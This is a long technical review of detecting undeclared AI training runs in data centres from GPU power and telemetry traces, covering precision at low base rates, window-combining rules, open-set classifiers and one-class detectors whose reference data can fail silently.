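Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated power readings from a whole data centre. Each training run had its own speed, and in some tests the speed drifted, as it does in practice when a GPU overheats or a network link becomes congested. Their detector follows the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. It found at least 96% of the training runs and raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary inference.

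The shared features make a detector less likely to miss new training runs, but Kimpson and colleagues' tests showed that these features don't prevent false alarms on other programs with a similar rhythm. So the case for expecting better results than in website fingerprinting is much stronger for the true positive rate than for the false positive rate.

A verifier can also check the signal against the work an operator has declared, whereas an eavesdropper on Tor has no such declaration to use. But an operator may disguise prohibited work, while people rarely choose web pages for their traffic patterns. A random sample of ordinary data-centre work would therefore help measure how often honest operators cause false alarms, but not how often dishonest ones escape detection.

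Base rates may also differ, because visits to a particular censored page are rare, while training can take up much of an AI data centre's time. With Deep Fingerprinting's error rates in the main test, precision would rise from 95.6% to 98.7% if half of all visits were to monitored pages. A training detector's precision would rise in the same way at a site where training is common and permitted. But at a site that has declared only inference, undeclared training might be as rare as visits to a censored page.

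### Is there a similar dataset for data centres?

A brief search found no public dataset that samples workloads in commercial AI data centres the way Shadbeh and colleagues sampled Tor traffic, though one may exist. The closest match is a dataset from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. According to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), the dataset contains the power draw of every GPU in use, measured ten times a second, and the scheduler's records of when each job started and ended.

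In the Supercloud data, changes in the number of GPUs in use explain only 31% of the variance in the cluster's power changes over five minutes. The rest comes from changes within running jobs. A detector tested only on laboratory recordings of steady, repetitive programs may therefore do worse on real jobs, whose power draw can change from one window to the next.

The data are also old and come from academic users. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) says they were collected from February to October 2021 and reports that image networks were the most common AI workload, with 1,431 jobs for the image network U-Net and 189 for the language model BERT. Such a collection includes little that represents today's language-model servers. Ten readings a second are enough to show a training cycle that repeats about once a second, but too few to show the 20-millisecond dips that Gargiulo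 and Kulp measure.

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes more recent data, collected over 31 days in February and March 2026 from a large academic cluster. The cluster ran training, batch inference and online serving. The data include job names and each GPU's power, activity and clock speeds, recorded every second. Rahman and Tajdari's detector also uses one reading a second, so researchers with access to these data could test a version of it on ordinary work that they did not choose.

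Shadbeh and colleagues' method treats all unlabelled traffic as unmonitored, which works because hardly anyone visits the monitored pages. Researchers could not apply it unchanged to an AI cluster. Much of the unlabelled work there may be training, so many apparent false alarms would be correct detections. The researchers would need to know which jobs involved training, and job names would show this only if users had chosen informative ones. For a commercial data centre, they would probably need the operator's help to label the jobs, and a verifier would then have to decide whether to trust those labels.

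## How often is an alarm right when the sought workload is rare?

Most of a monitor's alarms can be wrong even if every workload is familiar and the verifier knows the error rates exactly. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, 2018) illustrates this with a boy who cries wolf whenever he sees a wolf, and on 20% of the days when he doesn't. If a wolf comes once every 46 days, the boy gives one correct warning and about nine false ones in that time, so only 10% of his cries are correct.

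A false positive rate measured on familiar programs may not apply to new ones, which is a separate problem from rarity. Website fingerprinting studies often mixed the two, because adding unmonitored pages to a test also made monitored visits rarer. When Wang kept the ratio of unmonitored to monitored visits fixed, precision did not fall as the number of pages grew.

### Adding rarity to the formula

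Suppose an observer meets *N*<sub>P</sub> sought events, such as visits to monitored pages, and *N*<sub>N</sub> other events. The classifier can raise three kinds of alarm:

- True positives are sought events that it assigns to the right class. Their number is TPR × *N*<sub>P</sub>, where TPR is the true positive rate.
- Wrong positives are sought events that it assigns to a different sought class, for instance one monitored page mistaken for another. Their number is WPR × *N*<sub>P</sub>, where WPR is the wrong positive rate.
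- False positives are other events that it assigns to any sought class. Their number is FPR × *N*<sub>N</sub>, where FPR is the false positive rate.

Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of all alarms. Dividing top and bottom by *N*<sub>P</sub>, and writing *r* for *N*<sub>N</sub>/*N*<sub>P</sub>, gives what Wang calls r-precision:

precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + *r* × FPR)

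The ratio *r* is the number of other events for each sought one, so the base rate is 1/(1 + *r*). This ratio has to reflect the events the observer will meet in use. Wang objects in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* that earlier studies calculated precision from the counts in their test data. This calculation assumes that people visit monitored pages as often as the researchers did, which in many tests was about half the time.

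The formula counts wrong positives separately from false positives because only false positives grow with *r*. At *r* = 1,000, a classifier with a TPR of 90%, a WPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1% has a precision of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05 + 1), or 46%. If a researcher had tested it on equal numbers of sought and other events and counted wrong positives as false positives, its FPR would appear to be 5.1% and its precision at the same *r* less than 2%.

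Wang tested the neural network Deep Fingerprinting on 100 monitored pages and 80,000 others, and found a true-positive rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. He gives its precision as 99.5% at *r* = 1, 86% at *r* = 20 and 14% at *r* = 1,000. The 99.5% figure seems to leave out wrong positives. The other two figures imply a wrong-positive rate of about 4%, which would make the precision at *r* = 1 about 95%.

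### A training detector at four base rates

The telemetry detector built by Rahman and Tajdari has a recall of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. Training is the only sought class, so there are no wrong positives. The table applies these rates to 10,000 windows:

| Other windows per training window (*r*) | Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
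| 9 | 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 99 | 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes in the last three rows, but precision falls because there is less training to detect. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, but training made up about 62% of their runs, so *r* was only about 0.6. In the power traces Gargiulo and Kulp recorded, *r* was about 0.8.

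For 90% of alarms to be correct at *r* = 999, the false positive rate could be no higher than about 0.011%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a detector would have to classify about 27,000 independent non-training examples without a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari recorded fewer than 60 distinct workloads that involve no training. One of Wang's stricter classifiers raised no false alarms on the 80,000 unmonitored pages, but he could conclude only that its precision was at least 86% at *r* = 1,000.

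### Moving the threshold

Rahman and Tajdari's detector estimates the probability that a window contains training, and the user chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. They suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud company would prefer a higher threshold to avoid bothering its customers often.

A stricter setting improves precision only if it removes a larger share of false alarms than of correct ones. Wang points out that cancelling alarms at random lowers the false positive rate but leaves precision unchanged, because it removes correct alarms at the same rate. Suppose a stricter threshold lowered recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.3%. Precision would rise from 25% to 73% at *r* = 99, and from 3% to 21% at *r* = 999.

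Losing some recall to a stricter threshold matters little if the sought activity is long. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a detector that recognised only a few percent of training windows would still have many chances to notice a day-long run. Wang makes the same argument about people who keep returning to a page. But a stricter threshold won't prevent false alarms from an unfamiliar program that the detector confidently mistakes for training.

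### Combining windows

The main objection to the table is that a monitor can wait for several windows before acting. If errors in different windows are independent, each window labelled as training multiplies the odds of training by 0.989/0.0306, or about 32. At *r* = 999, the odds start at 1 to 999. One such window raises the probability of training to 3%, two in a row raise it to 51%, and three to 97%.

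A practical rule has to tolerate an occasional miss, for example by raising an alarm when at least three of five windows are flagged. If errors were independent across windows, this rule would lower the false positive rate from 3.06% to 0.027% and raise recall to almost 100%.

Now suppose that 1% of non-training work comes from unfamiliar programs that the detector mistakes for training in every window. On the other 99%, errors are independent and occur in 2.08% of windows. The overall false positive rate for single windows is still 3.06%, so a test reporting only this figure would not reveal the difference. The three-of-five rule now reduces the false positive rate only to about 1%, because it removes nearly all the independent errors and none of the systematic ones.

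| *r* | One window | Three of five, all errors independent | Three of five, 1% of other work always misread |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 97% | 99.97% | 99% |
| 9 | 78% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 99 | 25% | 97% | 50% |
| 999 | 3% | 79% | 9% |

Watching for longer would not improve the last column much. If a share *s* of other work is always mistaken for the sought workload, precision can't exceed 1/(1 + *rs*), however many windows the monitor combines. With *s* = 1% and *r* = 999, the limit is 9.1%. Perry's warning about lookalike web pages describes the same kind of error.

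Many of the errors made by Rahman and Tajdari's detector seem to persist with longer windows. Its accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 to 120 seconds. If brief random disturbances caused the errors, a window 24 times as long should have removed most of them. Some of the remaining errors therefore probably come from particular runs or workloads, although a classifier fitted to long windows also has fewer examples to learn from.

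### Voting on a real GPU

Kimpson used a three-of-five rule on an H200, with a new five-second window starting every second. In one test, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of decode windows. If those errors were independent, the rule should have produced about 0.06 alarms in the 28 minutes of decode he monitored, but it produced three. Overlap between the windows may be enough to explain this, because a single brief disturbance falls inside five successive windows and can cause all the flags needed for an alarm.

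Kimpson's main monitor, which he fitted only to permitted work, raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of such work. The server was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so this is weak evidence of the false alarm rate on a busy server. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but the decode recording is so short that the 95% upper limit on the rate is 6.3 alarms an hour.

When the monitor's reference recordings left out idle time and prefill, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Yet it raised only four alarms in more than eight hours, because each one stayed on. A verifier who counted alarms would see about 0.5 per hour and might think the monitor was working well. Verifiers can detect this kind of systematic error by measuring the share of time in alarm.

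### Five-minute windows and whole days

Kimpson and colleagues' October 2026 study of simulated data-centre power combined windows over a whole day. Each building runs one large job, either training or inference, alongside eight small training and fine-tuning jobs that account for a tenth of the peak power. The detector cuts a five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. To follow the drifting cycle of a training run, it then searches for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies and changes frequency as little as possible.

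At a false positive rate of 1% per five-minute window, the detector rarely misses undisguised training. But each day has 288 such windows, so that rate means about three false alarms per building per day. If errors were independent, 94% of days without a large training run would have at least one false alarm.

To judge a whole run, the researchers compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run. The share of those that score at least as high, counting the new window itself, is *p*. They convert *p* into a weight,

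*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

and multiply the weights of successive windows. When no large training run is present, *p* is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and the average weight is 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The verifier raises an alarm when it does. A window that outscores all 5,000 has a weight of about 35, so two in a row are enough.

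This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, a rate of 0.15%. The researchers measured detection over a whole day only for disguised training, and the test caught at least 87% of those runs. If one building-day in 1,000 involved undeclared training, about 37% of alarms would be correct at these rates. If any single flagged window were enough to raise an alarm, only about 0.1% of alarms would be correct.

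The low false alarm rate depends on how the simulated inference behaves. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms in a real building could be more correlated with each other, for example because the same background job runs for weeks. A harmless load that scored exactly at the 1% threshold would get a weight of 5 in every window, and the product of these weights would pass 1,000 after 25 minutes. Combining windows makes a false alarm almost certain on harmless loads with a training-like rhythm, such as the regular bursts of requests in their other experiment.

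The hardware can also produce a rhythm. On a single A100 GPU, the researchers measured a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second that came from the card's power management. It appeared when the load varied but not when the card was idle or under constant load. They suggest keeping a list of such rhythms for each building, as physicists do in searches for gravitational waves. Compiling the list would require access to the hardware, and a dishonest operator could exploit the list.

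### When there is little to find

Combining observations helps less when the activity being sought occupies only a small part of them. Wang simulated an eavesdropper who watches 1,000 page loads and decides whether the person visits monitored pages. A strict classifier identified 99% of people who made ten such visits and 63% of those who made two, and it accused no innocent people. At its ordinary setting, the same classifier accused 25% of innocent people when the decision rule was set to find ten visits, and 43% when it was set to find one. A short training job on a chip that mostly does other work poses a similar problem.

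### When training is common

At an AI company, training may be the usual workload. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training models and $2.7 billion on computing for inference in 2025. If spending is proportional to chip time, *r* is about 0.66, and Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would give a precision of 98%.

The base rate also depends on what the verifier is looking for. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If an agreement restricted only final runs, a detector for any kind of training would also flag experiments and smaller runs. At a company with OpenAI's proportions, if all the other research computing were training too, fewer than one alarm in ten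 would concern a final run. The other alarms would be correct about training but would not show a breach of the agreement.

A passive eavesdropper can't influence how often people visit monitored pages, as a blog post from Karlstad University notes. But operators may do less prohibited training if they expect a verifier to catch them. When monitoring deters violations, a smaller share of its alarms are correct, even if its error rates stay the same.

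### Checking each alarm another way

A low-precision alarm does less harm if it only starts an investigation. Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to look further and may have an innocent explanation. At *r* = 999, the first table implies about 32 investigations for each correct alarm. That may be acceptable if an investigation means comparing the alarm with a job log, but not if it means sending inspectors.

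A check on an alarm works best if it doesn't rely on the same signal as the classifier. *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles* (Pulls and Dahlberg, 2020) describes an eavesdropper who can find out whether anyone using Tor visited a particular site at a given time, for instance from domain look-up records. If the classifier's output is a site that nobody visited at that time, the eavesdropper discards it. In simulations, this left about one false positive per million traces for sites ranked around 10,000th in popularity, and fewer for less popular ones. The check helps less with very popular sites, because someone is nearly always visiting them. Pulls and Dahlberg conclude that when an eavesdropper has such a check, researchers should concentrate on recall, since false positives no longer limit the attack.

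If a check wrongly confirms a share *c* of false alarms and confirms every correct one, the formula for a training detector becomes

precision = TPR / (TPR + *r* × FPR × *c*)

With *r* = 999, *c* = 1% and Rahman and Tajdari's rates, precision rises from 3% to 76%. Such a check can also remove systematic errors, which combining windows cannot do, because a program that looks like training in every trace might not look like it in the job records.

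A job log alone is weak evidence if the verifier doesn't trust the operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stronger check, in which a data centre that both sides trust re-runs parts of the declared work to confirm the declaration. The data centre needs the code and model weights, which the operator may consider highly secret, so a verifier could use alarms to decide which parts to re-run.

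Such checks also change which errors take the most work to investigate. Independent false alarms each need their own investigation because they come from different workloads at different times. A program that triggers an alarm in every window may need only one investigation, after which the verifier can recognise it as permitted work. The verifier would still have to check that later alarms come from the same program and not from training that resembles it.

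## Can a classifier be made to answer "unknown"?

Researchers have several ways to let a classifier decline to name a workload, but each assumes something about how unfamiliar workloads differ from familiar ones. Nobody can fully test these assumptions, because they concern workloads that nobody has recorded.

### Rejecting answers with low confidence

The simplest rule is to answer "unknown" when a trace's highest class probability is below a cut-off. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this rule on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It assumes that a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones, even if its confidence in both is high. Their handwritten-digit classifier was on average 91% confident about random noise but usually even more confident about real digits, so a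 very high cut-off could still reject much of the noise.

They measured the separation by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at each possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

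| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence in unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| Photographs of 10 classes | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Messages on 15 subjects | Messages on 5 other subjects | 65% | 75% |
| News on 40 subjects | News on 12 other subjects | 47% | 95% |

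A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still make many errors. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts about 25% of unfamiliar ones. At an AUROC of 75%, it accepts about 76% of unfamiliar inputs. AUROC also does not account for how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Familiar recordings are enough to set a cut-off that accepts, say, 90% of familiar windows, but not to measure how many unfamiliar windows it lets through. Shuvo and colleagues set their cut-off this way in the 5G test, and it rejected barely more unfamiliar windows than familiar ones. *Application Inference using Machine Learning based Side Channel Analysis* (2019) reports a better result for a random forest that identified apps on a mobile device from changes in the processor's voltage and clock speed. A high cut-off rejected 94% of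 unfamiliar apps, but accuracy on known apps fell to 63%. With a lower cut-off, the forest rejected about 85% of unfamiliar apps and recognised more of the known ones.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* describes a confidence cut-off as a way of rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Such a cut-off can't catch a workload like the fluid-dynamics simulation in the earlier two-feature example, because the classifier was more confident about the simulation than about typical training.

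### Adding an "other" class

A classifier can also learn an extra label, "other", from background examples. Website fingerprinting studies have used thousands of unmonitored pages for this purpose. Gargiulo and Kulp's "non-AI" label is similar and has 25 workloads as its examples.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, point out that this method assumes the background examples represent the inputs the classifier will later receive. They illustrate this with another classifier of handwritten digits. Without background examples, it confidently labelled most characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, as digits. When they trained it with Latin letters as the "other" class, most Devanagari characters fell into that class, but many still overlapped with the digits, and the classifier gave some of these high confidence.

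An extra label also forces the network to group all unfamiliar inputs together, even if they have little in common. Dhamija and colleagues propose using background examples without adding a label. For a familiar example, the penalty during training is the usual one, −log *p*, where *p* is the confidence in the correct label. For a background example and *K* known labels, the penalty is

−(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>*K*</sub>) / *K*

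This penalty is smallest when the network divides its confidence evenly among the labels. With three labels, an even split gives a penalty of 1.10, while confidences of 98%, 1% and 1% give 3.08. The network therefore learns to spread its confidence on background examples, and a confidence cut-off can reject them. In the researchers' image tests, this training handled unfamiliar inputs better than either a cut-off on an ordinary network or an extra class.

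The network still learns to be unsure only from the background examples it is given. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither an extra class nor training on background examples solves the basic problem. A classifier learns which known label best fits an input, which may not require the information needed to tell whether any label fits.

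### Measuring distance from the known classes

Other methods reject a trace if it lies too far from the training examples. OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* introduced in 2015, adds such a check to a neural network that is already trained. For each class, it averages the network's raw scores over the training examples that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each example's scores lie from this average and fits a curve to the largest distances (20 in the main test). The curve, which comes from extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large or small values), converts a new input's distance from the average into a probability *w* that the input is an outlier for that class.

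OpenMax uses this probability to move part of a class's score to a new label, "unknown". If the class has score *s*, it keeps *s*(1 − *w*) and "unknown" receives *sw*. Suppose the raw scores for training, serving and rendering are 10, 2 and 1, which give "training" a confidence of 99.95%. If the trace is far from typical training and *w* is 0.9 for that class, its score falls to 1 and "unknown" gets 9, which gives "unknown" a confidence of 99.8%. If *w* is only 0.3, "training" keeps a score of 7 and remains the top label, with a confidence of 97%. The full method adjusts the ten highest-scoring classes this way, with smaller adjustments for lower-ranked ones, and also applies a confidence cut-off.

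OpenMax limits open-space risk by labelling inputs far from every class average as "unknown". The test used 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 unfamiliar classes and 15,000 artificial images that earlier researchers had designed to fool a classifier. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than the best confidence cut-off, a gain of about four percentage points. It is especially good at rejecting the artificial images, so the gain on ordinary unfamiliar photographs was probably smaller.

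OpenMax is less likely to reject close variants of a known class, such as a different species of shark, because their scores resemble the class average. Its results also depend on its settings. For example, fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made it reject more images, both unfamiliar and familiar. The developers recommend choosing the settings using some unfamiliar images, so the method still depends partly on examples of what it should reject.

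The statistical assumptions can also fail. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (Vignotto and Engelke, 2018) found that a related method, the extreme value machine, can fail even on fairly simple tasks when known and unknown classes have different shapes in the feature space. The paper's two replacements are more robust in such cases but still assume that points very far from the training data are more likely to be unknown.

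Distance can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if their features differ from those of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance measure to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. In tests with larger networks, measuring distance along only the most informative directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set gave worse results on other sets.

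Random forests allow a different measure of distance between traces. In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues calculated the share of trees in which two traces reach the same leaf, the final region into which a tree sorts them. They used this measure and the forest's confidence to divide a long power trace into stretches and assign each stretch to one of 21 known programs. On average, they assigned 78% of the data points correctly. They did not test traces that included unknown programs. The measure may not work well for those, because leaves at the edge of the training data extend far beyond it, so a distant trace can reach the same leaves as a familiar one.

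### Unfamiliar jobs on a supercomputer

Supercomputer operators also want to know what their machines are running. Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018), in *Taxonomist*, mention blocking cryptocurrency mining and password cracking as one reason. To track energy use, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues built an open-set classifier for Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using real jobs from 2021 (*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*).

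Each job's power profile shows the average power of the computers it ran on, at ten-second intervals. Karimi and colleagues calculated 186 features of each profile, such as mean power and the number of rises and falls of different sizes in each quarter of the run. A neural network condensed these to ten. The researchers had no labels for the jobs, so they used a clustering algorithm to group jobs with similar profiles. They kept 119 clusters and treated each as a class.

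They then trained a neural network to place jobs of the same class close together and jobs of different classes far apart. If a new job lies further than a set distance from the centre of every class, the network labels it "unknown". Otherwise, a second network assigns it to one of the known classes.

To test rejection, the researchers kept some of the 119 classes out of training and used them as unknowns. Open-set accuracy was 93% with 17 known classes and 87% with 111. The second network, tested only on jobs from known classes, named the right class 93% of the time with 17 classes and 86% of the time with all 119. In a stricter test, they trained both networks on the first months of data and tested them on later jobs:

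| Training period | Known classes | Right class, next week | Right class, next three months | Open-set accuracy, next week | Open-set accuracy, next three months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 52 | 76% | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| 3 months | 80 | 79% | 66% | 87% | 85% |
| 6 months | 96 | 90% | 64% | 90% | 89% |
| 9 months | 96 | 87% | 49% | 85% | 82% |

Open-set accuracy hardly fell over three months, but accuracy at naming known classes fell to between 49% and 66%. All of those jobs belonged to known classes, so new classes can't explain the fall. In the first test, the researchers split the year's jobs into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Both parts probably included jobs from the same period, which would have made that test easier.

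Karimi and colleagues describe open-set accuracy as the accuracy on unknown jobs, but they report that it is poor when the distance limit is very small. A limit that small would make the network reject nearly every job, so its accuracy on unknown jobs would be high. The reported figures therefore probably include known jobs too, in which case the share of unknown jobs the network catches could be higher or lower than those figures. The paper gives no separate rate for known jobs wrongly rejected.

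The tests also used only unknown jobs that fit into clear clusters. The researchers began with about 200,000 jobs, but the 119 clusters contain only about 60,000, because they left out clusters that had fewer than 50 jobs or mixed several patterns. Many of the excluded jobs may be the kind a deployed classifier would find hardest, and the tests don't show whether it would reject them.

This system groups jobs by their pattern of power use, so two programs with similar profiles can belong to the same class, and one program can appear in several classes. This suits an operator who wants to manage energy, but a verifier would still have to find out what each pattern represents.

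Karimi and colleagues designed the system to expand its list of classes. The clustering algorithm runs again on the rejected jobs every three to four months. If it finds a large new group, an expert decides whether the group is consistent enough to become a class, and the researchers retrain both networks. The number of known classes in the table shows how quickly a list based on one month of jobs becomes incomplete. A verifier who used this procedure would also need the expert to check that the new work was permitted, because prohibited work could form a large, consistent group too.

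### Learning only the permitted work

A one-class model learns only from permitted work, so it doesn't need a list of alternatives. Kimpson's November 2026 study tested this approach on an H200 GPU, using 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from 62 runs. The permitted work was decode, prefill and idle time for one small language model.

His detector is an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the recorded windows at a random value of that feature. An unusual window usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The detector converts the average number of splits into a score that is higher for more unusual windows.

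Kimpson fitted the forest to just under an hour of permitted work: about half an hour of decode and a quarter of an hour each of prefill and idle time. To set the alarm threshold, he scored windows from recordings of decode and idle time made on another day and took the 95th percentile of the scores. He calls both sets of recordings the reference.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, which included ordinary training and training disguised in five ways, although neither part of the reference contained any training. On new recordings of permitted work, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. When it ran continuously with the three-of-five rule, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, the shortest about five seconds long. The median delay before an alarm was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared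 work, while the GPU was idle.

A classifier that also learned from labelled examples of training caught the same 188 episodes, but with three false alarms instead of one. The main advantage of the one-class detector is therefore that it needs no examples of prohibited work, so a verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

The separation was narrow, however. Permitted windows scored 0.39 to 0.68, and windows of training and non-AI work scored 0.66 to 0.71. Kimpson found an AUROC of 99.4% between declared decode and the hidden training run that was hardest to distinguish from it. The disguises were not designed to defeat this detector, and he did not test the disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies.

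### Loud and silent failures

The detector's results depend on what the reference contains. Kimpson changed it in several ways and measured how well the detector recognised one type of hidden training, which ran beside declared inference:

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Hidden training flagged | Permitted work |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | Few windows flagged |
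| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | All prefill and idle windows flagged |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | No prefill windows flagged, no alarms on decode or idle |

The second row shows what Kimpson calls a loud failure. The forest was not trained on prefill or idle time, so both look unusual and set off alarms. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the GPU is idle is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

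In the third row, the detector misses all 188 hidden episodes and raises no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier sees what a working detector would show if nothing were hidden. The forest was fitted only on decode, so it still gives idle windows high scores. Those windows make up half of the threshold recordings, so the 95% mark falls among their scores and the threshold rises above the scores of training. A verifier responding to false alarms could easily cause this by adding recordings of the missing work to the threshold data without refitting the forest.

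A silent failure can also occur if the reference recordings include training. Any training in the recordings used to fit the forest makes training look normal. The threshold also rises if the data used to set it include training, and making about 5% of that data training was enough to hide one type of disguised training completely. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier watch the recording of the reference closely enough to be sure the operator isn't training at the same time.

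A verifier can expose some silent failures by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. The complete detector flagged every window of ordinary training. The detector in the third row flagged only 0.17%, so a single known run would have revealed the problem. But ordinary training differs greatly from permitted work, and a detector can pass this check while missing training that resembles permitted work more closely. When training in the threshold data hid the disguised run completely, the detector still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training windows. The known examples therefore have to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training would, so the verifier again needs some idea of what an operator might try.

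### The same work on another day

A reference can also become inaccurate when the permitted work stays the same. In a smaller experiment, Kimpson built a reference from each of three runs on different days, using ten decode windows spread over about four minutes of the run. On average, a reference flagged 29% of decode windows from the other days.

It also flagged 11% of the remaining windows from the same run, so part of the 29% comes from using only ten windows. The other 18 points seem to come from differences between recording sessions, though some of the runs also followed different protocols. For two runs recorded two days apart under the same protocol, using either as the reference flagged 22% of the other's windows.

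With the full reference, which drew on several days, the detector flagged only 0.6% of decode windows on the test day. The rate for idle windows was less stable, at 9% on the day that supplied the threshold data but only 0.1% on the day before. Kimpson concludes that verifiers should record the reference over several sessions. All his decode recordings come from within five days, so they don't show whether a reference would still work months later or after a software update.

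### Closing the world by declaration

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) discusses a similar difficulty in using machine learning to find network intruders. Kimpson cites it for the point that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. If people can use a network in new ways, unusual traffic is often harmless. A cloud data centre has the same difficulty if its customers can run any program.

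Kimpson argues that an agreement can remove this difficulty by requiring the operator to declare all the work its chips do. The verifier can then treat any undeclared program as an anomaly, however ordinary it is. Suppose a customer starts a fluid-dynamics simulation that the verifier has never recorded. An alarm from a training detector would be a false positive, but an alarm from a detector of undeclared work would be correct, because the operator should have declared the simulation. The rule makes the list of permitted work complete without requiring the verifier to record every possible program.

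*Catch Me If You Can* (2020) identifies programs on a supercomputer from their power use. It compares its method to specification-based intrusion detection, which checks behaviour against a description of what should happen, rather than to a search for outliers. The method identified most programs with precision and recall as high as 90% when only one program was running on a rack of machines. The paper calls full coverage of all possible training data unrealistic. If the operator declares its work, a verifier's training data needs to cover only that work.

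That could still be a lot of work. Kimpson's declaration covered three workloads of a single small model on one GPU. An operator that serves many models to many users would have to declare far more, and the verifier would have to record all of it. Kimpson did not test how the detector's accuracy or resource needs change as the list grows. A longer list may also make it easier to hide training, because each addition widens the range of signals the detector accepts.

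The verifier must also check that the recordings show what the operator claims. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the warhead used to make the template is genuine. He suggests that an existing training classifier could screen recordings that the operator presents as permitted work. But the hardened classifier he considered for this had labelled all his ordinary prefill as training, so it would reject some genuine recordings.

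Even with a complete and genuine reference, an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. On the test day, the one-class detector was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, while the classifier that had learned from examples of training raised no alarms. A higher score from the detector doesn't make training more likely, because training and non-AI work have similar scores. The detector also flagged every window of a run that carried out training steps but discarded each update, so an alarm can't show that the operator trained a model.
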